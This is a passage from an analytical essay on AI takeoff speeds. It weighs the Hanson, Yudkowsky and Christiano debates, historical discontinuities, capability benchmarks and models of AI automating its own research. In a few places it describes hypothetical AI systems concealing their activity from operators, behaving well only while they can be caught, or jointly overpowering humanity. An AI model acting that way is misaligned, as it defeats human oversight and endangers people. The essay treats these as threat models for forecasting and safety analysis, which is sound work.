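Language models have largely supplied that evidence. Developers took one basic kind of neural network, trained it on far more text with far more computing power, and got systems that could translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems. Hanson had thought brain emulation was the most likely route to human-level AI, and in 2017 he still estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. Yudkowsky's side has done much better on both the route and the pace.

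The result supports only part of what Yudkowsky said in 2008, because the simplicity he argued for has weakened his case for a sudden explosion. He has since acknowledged that simple systems became general sooner than he had expected, and that they might pass human level through scale alone, without recursive self-improvement. He added that this makes it more plausible that AI will remain for a while at levels that are interesting but short of superintelligence.

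Human knowledge looked less important in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games, but language models depend on the writing of millions of people. Hanson was right that this knowledge matters. Individual companies have still built general systems, because one training run can absorb much of it.

Hanson's prediction that no project would pull far ahead of the others has held up well so far. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of language models into a single Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leading model stayed on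 top for about seven weeks.

That count slightly overstates the evidence for Hanson, because it treats every model as a separate competitor. In Epoch AI's list of record-holders among reasoning models, o1 follows o1-mini and o3-pro follows o3, and all four are from OpenAI. Companies must therefore have held the lead for longer than their individual models did.

The followers are close too. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The average gap was 8 points on the index, which is closer to seven months of progress at the frontier's pace since September 2024, about 14 points a year. The real gap may be larger still, because Epoch AI warns that the index may overrate some models whose developers tuned them to well-known tests. Chinese models have trailed American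 ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average (Epoch AI).

These figures also omit much of what companies keep private. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and selected partners used it to find and fix bugs before any public release. That June, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before Mythos. Epoch only tentatively attributes the spike to AI, but the spike suggests how much a model can do before most people have access to it. Epoch's table of models also lists an unreleased Google DeepMind mathematics system without a score. So a company's private lead may be longer than its public one, though its rivals may also have unreleased models.

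### Why a small lead could become a large one

People did most of the AI research during the period these figures cover. Researchers at rival companies thought at about the same speed, read the same papers and sometimes changed jobs, so a better model gave its owner only a modest advantage in building the next one. Once AI systems do the research, the company with the best model will also have the best researchers. Hanson's own list of factors that widen gaps includes this kind of cumulative advantage.

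A lead of a fixed time also gives a larger advantage when growth is faster. This was the basis of Kokotajlo's case for a decisive strategic advantage in a soft takeoff. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader but is always seven weeks or four months behind. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be at different doubling times, including those Hanson forecasts.

| Doubling time | Seven-week lead | Four-month lead |
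|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.6% ahead | 1.6% ahead |
| 1 year | 10% ahead | 26% ahead |
| 1 month | 3 times as large | 16 times as large |
| 1 week | 128 times as large | About 170,000 times as large |

Hanson could answer that the delay will shrink as growth speeds up. In *Outside View of Singularity* he considers a case where a first mover's advantage lasts for a constant fraction of a doubling time. Four months is one forty-fifth of a 15-year doubling time, and the same fraction of a one-month doubling time is about 16 hours. If rivals could always catch up within that fraction, the leader would never be more than 1.6 per cent ahead, however fast the economy grew.

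Their disagreement is largely about whether copying would speed up as much as invention. Copying might keep pace, since AI researchers could study a rival's products as quickly as they could design new ones. But a follower can study only what the leader releases or fails to protect, and it needs enough chips to use what it learns. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep their discoveries secret, and those reasons grow stronger as discoveries become more valuable.

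Yudkowsky's threshold would make past gaps even less informative. If progress is flat below the threshold and explosive above it, two companies could trade the lead every seven weeks until one of them crossed it. The 17 changes of lead are therefore compatible with his theory, but almost any other record would have been too, so he needs separate evidence that AI progress has a threshold.

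## Christiano's continuity argument and the record of past technological jumps

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AI developers are unlikely to cross a threshold like Yudkowsky's without warning. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the original, so somebody will probably build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still have an enormous impact. Christiano therefore expects that before any AI can make the world economy grow by 100 per cent a year, a weaker one will make it grow by perhaps 50 per cent. He thinks the gap will probably be years, not months or decades.

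Christiano's argument assumes that many people are trying to build powerful AI. Suppose a company can raise $1 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasons that six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in those six months. Competition should therefore produce a series of increasingly capable systems before any very powerful one, unless investors overlook an opportunity or engineers can't build a system of intermediate capability.

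The two sides mostly disagree about what the world will look like just before superintelligence. Christiano expects weaker AI to have transformed it already. In the picture he opposes, life goes on much as it did in 2018 until one project is about to dominate everyone. The difference affects what people should do now. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people who expect a slower takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right in advance and work more on being able to steer governments and companies.

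### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly today's pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
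| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Even a slow takeoff is therefore fast by historical standards. China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year during its long boom, and the world economy has never grown at close to 19 per cent a year.

A comment on the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that the test guarantees little warning. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. In the table below, human output starts at 100 and grows by 3 per cent a year.

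| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 12.5 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 37.5 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Output more than doubles in the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But growth in the first year is only 6 per cent, which a government might attribute to a good year, and three years later machines produce half of all output. If AI output grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI made up only about a ninth of the economy. Total output would have risen by about a quarter in the four years before that, so the takeoff would count as fast.

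The test is also subject to the problems of measuring output. Suppose statisticians track the cost of a fixed basket of goods, and AI makes half the basket ten times cheaper while the other half stays the same. Measured output rises by 82 per cent. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, measured output only doubles, because the other half now accounts for nearly all the cost. People could also lose control of AI before output accelerates, since a system doesn't have to increase output to copy itself or break into a power grid.

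Skipping a step would be very unusual by the standards of economic history. AI Impacts looked for precedents, and one possible case falls between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, but figures on world output for that period are mostly guesswork.

### What chimpanzees imply about weaker AI

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species have similar brains, but only humans have built nuclear reactors. If the last AI before human level resembles a chimpanzee, it will be almost useless, and the next one will come as a shock.

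Christiano answered that evolution selects for the reproductive success of individuals, not for usefulness, and a chimpanzee with a slight gift for science would have gained nothing from it. Human dominance over other species was nearly a side effect. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so they will find and sell each partial ability as it becomes possible. He expected the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee to be nothing like a real one, and thought it could probably have dominated the world of 2018.

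In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divides this answer into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for the ability to accumulate culture all along. The second is that developers will keep selecting for whatever makes AI more capable. This second claim is more doubtful than it looks, because developers follow fashions and copy each other. They might overlook a simple and powerful change for years and then stumble on it, much as evolution did. Christiano's defenders can reply that developers' aims matter more than their cleverness, since even clumsy developers will accumulate the small improvements if they keep testing their systems for usefulness.

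Yudkowsky replied in September 2021 with section-by-section comments on the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He says that evolution's aims are irrelevant. Natural selection trained our ancestors to chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the resulting brains could also design a nuclear plant. The genetic change since our common ancestor with chimpanzees was fairly small. So for at least one kind of mind, a small change in design gives a huge and very general gain in ability, and AI developers could come across another such kind.

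Yudkowsky is right that such a step is possible, but his argument doesn't show that AI will be nearly useless until someone takes it. He allowed that gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments developers use to train neural networks, might follow a smoother path than evolution did. Since then, language models have been worth a lot of money for several years while remaining worse than people at many things, which makes them much more like the AI chimpanzee Christiano described than like a real chimpanzee.

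Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects a related argument, that because evolution built brains that learn far faster than evolution does, training will create something inside an AI that improves far faster than training can. The parallel is doubtful if, as Hanson thought, people pulled ahead of chimpanzees by passing on what they knew. A language model trains on that accumulated knowledge from the start, so it has less to gain than early humans did from starting to pass knowledge on.

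### Weak precursors and hidden thresholds

Yudkowsky also doubted that the economy could absorb weaker AI quickly enough to double in four years. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and nearly all the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly help. Perfect machine translation would likewise leave most barriers to trade and migration in place. He thought governments could already double world output by opening borders and letting people build houses, but they choose not to, and they could also forbid AI to build houses. He expected world output to stay on trend until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone.

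This reply weakens Christiano's test more than his argument. If regulators hold back a capable AI, its abilities may still have improved gradually, and anyone who tried it could have noticed the improvement. But Christiano also claimed that weaker AI would transform the world first, and slow institutions are a good reason to doubt that claim. The delay will vary widely between industries. A hospital may need years to approve a new tool, while a software company can start using one the same day.

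Thresholds pose a more serious threat, because an AI's effects can jump even when its abilities improve smoothly. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators. It has every reason to behave well, since they would catch it if it didn't, but that reason disappears once an AI can hide everything. That might happen only two hours later, and the only sign beforehand would be a system that seemed very careful to do nothing wrong.

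He took another example from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its initial size after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold. The difference between an AI that is mediocre at improving itself and one that is good at it could be just as small.

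Enrico Fermi's team, which built the first such pile in Chicago in 1942, took measurements as the pile grew and knew roughly when it would become self-sustaining. The threshold was sharp, but they could see it coming because they knew from theory what to measure. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* argues that a steady line on a graph may well continue for another year or two, but that nobody knows which height on the graph corresponds to which real-world event.

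Yudkowsky's best point is that Christiano's scenario requires that some AI be general enough to double the world economy in four years, and that nobody build anything general enough to end that period early. Christiano can answer that each of these systems will also have weaker predecessors. But that guarantees only the order in which the systems arrive, and the essay gives much less reason to think they will arrive years apart.

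The two men would also draw different conclusions from the same events. Christiano said that the greater the effect of weak AI on the world, the more the evidence favours his view, because Yudkowsky expects little effect. Most of that evidence might arrive only as the impact of such systems rose from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Yudkowsky pointed to sudden advances in ability, such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He thought Christiano could always find some graph afterwards on which they looked smooth.

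In a follow-up discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the AlphaGo jump. He asked whether Yudkowsky expected the arrival of neural networks to produce a noticeable jump in a graph of chess programs' strength. This was a fair way to make the dispute testable, since it fixed the measure before anyone looked at the result. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky made so few predictions that hardly anything could count as evidence against his view. Yudkowsky could still be right, but his position does make it hard to tell whether he is wrong until very late.

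Yudkowsky also disputed that gradual change would lead to a sensible response. He noted that Covid arrived in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough for themselves. He granted that developers might make money from weaker systems for a while, but thought everyone would die anyway.

### The search for past jumps

Christiano claimed that history mostly supported his view. To find out how often technology has jumped, AI Impacts examined 38 measures of progress, including the heights of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the number of books printed. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarised the results.

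AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have advanced abruptly, rather than sampling at random. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes collecting about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching for images of graphs with sudden jumps, and offering rewards, which Discover reported as $50 to $500 for a strong example. AI Impacts then kept the cases it could find usable data for.

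The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, minus the years that had actually passed. In their example, a measure has been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump "large" if it exceeded 100 years, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend and was not just noise in the data.

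Ten events passed both tests: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
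| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

These figures depend on the choice of measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for a text of more than about 1,400 words. The figures also depend on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which grows towards infinity as it approaches a particular date. If AI progress follows a hyperbola, an advance that fits the trend could look like a sharp break to a forecaster who expected exponential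 growth.

Where the jumps occurred gives Christiano's argument some support. AI Impacts (2015), the project's main page, which was updated until 2021, separates features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well it does its main job. The 16 product features had 32 large jumps, including those that were not robust, while the six measures of overall product performance had none. Christiano would predict this, since people work hardest to improve the things they care about most and so leave fewer easy gains, but six measures is a very small sample.

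The history of transatlantic flight favours Yudkowsky. Aeroplanes got faster year by year, but until 1919 none had the range to fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean nonstop. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had that range in 1903, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years of progress ahead of the ships. By 1919, aeroplanes crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Steady progress in speed and range had produced a sudden jump in the record for crossing the Atlantic. The jump could not have been predicted from shipping records alone, but it could have been predicted by plotting aeroplanes' speed and range, and Grace makes the same point about missiles.

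### Nuclear weapons as a test case

Christiano himself names nuclear weapons as the exception. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half as powerful as an equal weight of TNT to about twice as powerful, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a further eleven doublings. At the earlier rate, that would have taken more than 5,500 years by this rough calculation. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a more careful estimate of about 7,000 years, and more than 3,000 under other assumptions.

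The jump vanishes if we measure energy per dollar. An early bomb cost about $335 million in 2014 prices to manufacture and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, so the equivalent of a ton of TNT cost nearly $17,000, or about $111,000 if we include the cost of developing the bomb. TNT itself cost about $10,000 a ton. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the bomb, because the price of TNT leaves out the casing and the other parts of a weapon, but nuclear weapons still offered no great saving at first.

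Besides dollars per ton, military planners cared that one aircraft could now destroy a city. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano estimates that the bomb took about four years to develop and about four more to become much cheaper than conventional bombing. He guesses that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons amounted to a decisive strategic advantage, and that any other technology would require a much longer lead. The United States had almost exactly that lead, from its first test in July 1945 to the Soviet one in August 1949. Several readers replied that the United States could not have won a war with this lead. It had fewer than a hundred bombs even in 1948, and slow bombers would have had to carry them past jet fighters. One of these readers added that AI would differ, because copying finished software takes almost no time, while enriching uranium took huge factories.

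Christiano thinks nuclear weapons arrived abruptly for unusual reasons. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing useful in between. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so engineers couldn't start with a cheap, weak bomb and improve it. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* adds that most physicists thought the bomb impossible until a few years before it existed, and that governments judged it worth a significant share of national income as soon as they took it seriously. Competitors had no time to develop intermediate weapons. AI is different in this respect, since companies have known for years that better systems would be valuable and have spent heavily to build them.

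Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes the jump in explosive power from the jump in Yudkowsky's analogy, in which a single pile goes from inert to violently reactive as its builders add uranium. An AI that abruptly began to improve itself could fit his analogy even if AI progress had been smooth until then.

### How much the sample can bear

Twelve of the 38 measures, or 32 per cent, had at least one large and robust jump. The researchers went looking for jumps and paid people to suggest them, so this figure doesn't estimate how often technologies jump. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Other biases lower the figure. A jump can go unnoticed where nobody kept records, and the researchers set aside many apparent jumps because the earlier data were too poor. Of the 39 large discontinuities they counted, they judged only 14 robust,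 spread over the ten events.

The results also look more or less reassuring depending on whether jumps are measured against years or against progress. On average, each measure had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, which makes one in the next decade look very unlikely. But such jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all progress in the sample. That share seems a better guide for AI, where a few years can bring more change than bridge builders saw in a century. Grace also found that jumps often coincided with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change came with a jump. After the discovery of ceramic superconductors, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before.

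The sample included two measures of AI: the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Neither was ten years ahead of its trend, but ten years is a very demanding standard for such a fast-moving field, and the image-recognition trend was only two years long.

### A smooth index and an abrupt benchmark

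Christiano's test cannot yet distinguish his view from Yudkowsky's, because world output is still growing by about 3 per cent a year, as both would expect at this stage. Measures of what AI can do change much sooner than output does.

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen at a steady rate since 2024. It was 150 in August 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-5, and 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Epoch estimates a rise of 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, the 17-point gain would have taken about fourteen months, and it took thirteen. By AI Impacts' method, Astra was at most two months ahead of trend.

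The pace of progress changed earlier. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. A forecast that extended the old trend would now be about two years behind, although no single model caused the gap.

The research organisation METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, based partly on other versions of the measure, are closer to four months. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut some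 recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Progress has sped up according to all these estimates, but by less according to the later ones.

At this speed, AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity is too high to be useful. Ten years of progress at one doubling every 89 days is 41 doublings, or a factor of two trillion. A one-year jump would not count as a discontinuity, but it would take a model from two-hour tasks to tasks of more than thirty hours, which a company or government might find very hard to handle.

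METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimates the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current task set. As of early October, METR does not appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra. If a newer model had jumped from tasks that take days to tasks that take months, this measure would capture the jump poorly.

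ARC-AGI-3 looks much more like a jump. In this test, an AI must work out the rules of small, unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

These scores conflict less with Epoch's index than they seem to. If we treat each score as a chance of success, the odds were about 1 to 199 in March, roughly tripled every month until July, and then rose at nearly the same monthly rate until September. When odds grow at a steady rate, the percentage barely changes near zero and then climbs quickly through the middle of its range, which looks like a sudden leap. Three scores from two companies' models can't establish a steady trend, but they fit one quite well.

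Tasks with many steps have the same effect. If a puzzle takes 20 correct moves in a row, a model that gets each move right 75 per cent of the time solves it 0.3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per move it succeeds 12 per cent of the time, and at 97 per cent, 54 per cent. Test designers choose tasks that current models fail, so each new test starts near zero and the leap looks more dramatic. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Epoch's index combines many tests whose scores rise steeply at different times, so the leaps largely average out.

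Some of the leap may also come from the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. The second result isn't comparable with the earlier scores, but it shows that a change outside the model can raise a score by 37 points.

A smooth index is good evidence for Christiano's view that general ability has so far advanced without jumps, but much weaker evidence that the effects will be smooth. If one ability, such as hiding plans from the people who run the system, matters far more than the rest, an average over dozens of tests would barely change when the system became good enough at it. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators at once, using methods that can detect a break in a trend as well as extrapolate it. The indicator they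 consider most relevant to sudden gains is how much AI systems speed up AI research, which AI companies are best placed to measure.

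## Models of AI automating AI research

AI companies already use their models to help with AI research, so some of the feedback that Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil had left out now exists. Whether this feedback could take AI from human level to superintelligence within months depends on how much of the research AI can do and how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Economists have long studied both questions for ordinary industries, and several researchers have adapted the economists' models to AI.

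### Davidson's compute-centred model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built one of the most detailed of these models for the funder Open Philanthropy. He measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the number of calculations in a training run with the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms get the same result from a tenth of the calculations, each calculation counts as ten. For the largest training run in the world:

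effective compute = software quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

If software doubles in quality, chips get 1.4 times better and spending triples, effective compute rises 8.4-fold.

Davidson then estimates how much more effective compute it takes to get from AI that can readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them. "Readily" means that a business could profitably rearrange its work around the AI within a year. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, but he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

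The evidence for this gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough to close the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. He gets a much smaller estimate from human brains. If a brain 10 per cent larger adds about 5 IQ points, a brain ten times larger would add about 120, and a model ten times larger might need 100 times as much computation to train. He calls this extrapolation heroic. It also assumes that all abilities improve together, but AI can be very good at one task and very bad at another, so AI might do a fifth of all work long before it could do the rest.

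Rising investment alone would take about eight years to cross a gap of 10,000 in a simple version of the model and about twelve in a fuller one. When Davidson lets AI automate part of the research along the way, the twelve years fall to about five.

Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks in a research project. The staff can then put all their time into the other half, so the project gets twice as much done as long as the AI keeps up. If the AI does its half much faster than people did, output rises further, but the human half increasingly limits it. In general, if AI automates a share x of the tasks, Davidson's formula multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). Under his guess about the strength of the bottleneck, the multiplier can reach at most the cube of that number, even with unlimited AI labour.

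| Share of tasks automated | Minimum boost | Maximum boost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Most of the acceleration comes as automation nears completion. Going from zero to 50 per cent automation doubles the minimum boost, and so does going from 90 to 95 per cent. These are immediate boosts to research effort, and progress would rise by less over time as ideas became harder to find. The full model also includes work that cannot be done by thinking, such as running experiments on physical equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

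### How long the transition takes

Davidson ran the model many times with different assumptions, then adjusted the results by eye for things the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps and delays in deployment. The table gives the number of years AI takes to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of tasks to 100 per cent, assuming it reaches 100 per cent by 2100.

| Chance of a transition this short or shorter | Model, whole economy | Model, AI research | Davidson's view, whole economy | Davidson's view, AI research |
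|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

The periods for AI research are longer because they start earlier. Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than most work, so companies would already have automated much of it by the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's tasks.

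Davidson's median of three years, which sounds like a soft takeoff, covers only the period leading up to human-level AI. His best guess is that going from there to superintelligence would take less than a year, because so many AIs would be available to do the research. His model therefore predicts a few years of increasingly obvious change, followed by what may well be a hard takeoff to superintelligence. His post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives about a 15 per cent chance that even the earlier stage would take less than a year without any break in the trend. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope may be continuous but is still dangerous.

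According to the post, if the difficulty of human-level AI stays the same, a longer takeoff also means that useful AI arrives earlier and starts speeding up research earlier. When Davidson adjusted the model to make the takeoff two years shorter, human-level AI arrived three years later. The trade-off is that some of the extra time to adapt in a longer takeoff would come from the takeoff starting sooner.

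His results also depend on his assumption that human-level AI is very hard to build, requiring about 10^36 calculations with the algorithms of 2020. The model's median date for it was 2043. If it requires far fewer calculations, the gap must be smaller and companies can cross it faster, so anyone who expects human-level AI by 2030 should expect a shorter takeoff than the table shows.

Davidson expects the effects of AI that does what people want to lag behind its abilities, because firms and regulators would take perhaps ten years to put it to work in nearly all tasks. If AI does not do what people want, its effects could come faster than its abilities grow, because systems that realised they could together overpower humanity would not wait for permission.

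### A loop that needs no new chips

Factories take years to build, so AI probably couldn't improve its own hardware in weeks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, examines what would happen if AI did all the software research while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run many copies at once. For the leading models of early 2025, the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, and within a few years it could be millions. These counts may overstate the initial workforce, because the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computation for each second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand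 people, though the computation needed would fall as the software improved.

Forethought's central quantity is r, the number of times software output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Output is the amount of cognitive work that the fixed stock of chips can do. Each doubling of output doubles the AI workforce, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress slows if r is below 1.

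The first doubling in the table takes a month, which is fast but plausible if AI has just taken over research that used to double software about every six months.

| Doubling | AI workforce | Work needed, r = 0.7 | Days, r = 0.7 | Work needed, r = 1.4 | Days, r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Second | 2 | 2.7 | 41 | 1.6 | 25 |
| Third | 4 | 7.2 | 55 | 2.7 | 20 |
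| Fourth | 8 | 19.5 | 74 | 4.4 | 17 |
| Fifth | 16 | 52.5 | 100 | 7.2 | 14 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. When r is 0.7, the work needed to double software quality grows faster than the workforce, so each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. When r is 1.4, the workforce grows faster than the work, and each doubling takes 18 per cent less time. The intervals then shrink as they do in Solomonoff's model, and software would become infinitely good after about five and a half months if r never fell. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, p is 2 − 1/r, which is about 0.57 when r is 0.7 and 1.29 when r is 1.4.

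A fading feedback loop can still produce fast progress. With r at 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. Forethought thinks this may roughly match a year of recent progress from all sources, including new chips and higher spending, but it would happen when AI was already good enough to replace its own developers.

When r is close to 1, the loop's initial pace matters at least as much as the exact value of r. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold improvement takes about 14 months when r is 0.9 and about eight months when r is 1.1. If the first doubling took six months, both times would be six times longer.

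### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, Forethought uses a median improvement of 28 per cent a year and growth of about 7 per cent a year in computer-science jobs and degrees. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. The other figures in the table come from Epoch AI's analyses, as Forethought reports them.

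| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought gives image recognition more weight than the other fields because it is closest to modern AI, but even there the range is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate measures effort by the number of researchers, which would be misleading if their average ability had changed. It also covers only the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. Forethought argues that r should be higher to account for new abilities and for gains made after training, and raises the range to 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly.

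In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate after AI took over the research. The evidence leans slightly towards an accelerating loop, but the adjustments rest on judgement and are larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1, so it remains uncertain whether progress would accelerate.

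Davidson and Houlden also include two effects that slow the acceleration. First, researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. If this halves the exponent in the formula, then when r is 1.4 each doubling takes 91 per cent as long as the last, instead of 82 per cent. Second, r falls as software approaches the best that the hardware could support. They guess that this software would be between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient than the first fully automated research systems.

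One model starts with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally good copies, each thinking 30 times faster. Its estimate is that this would immediately make software progress about eight times faster, with a plausible range of 2 to 32 times.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into a year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
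| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years of AI progress in one year would be roughly the advance from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from there to OpenAI's o3. Those three years include progress that would normally come from additional computing power, so software alone would have to supply about six years of its usual progress. Such a year would be very difficult to manage, but the change would be much slower than the takeoff within days that Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought possible. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers not to trust its exact numbers.

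### Thorstad and the diminishing supply of ideas

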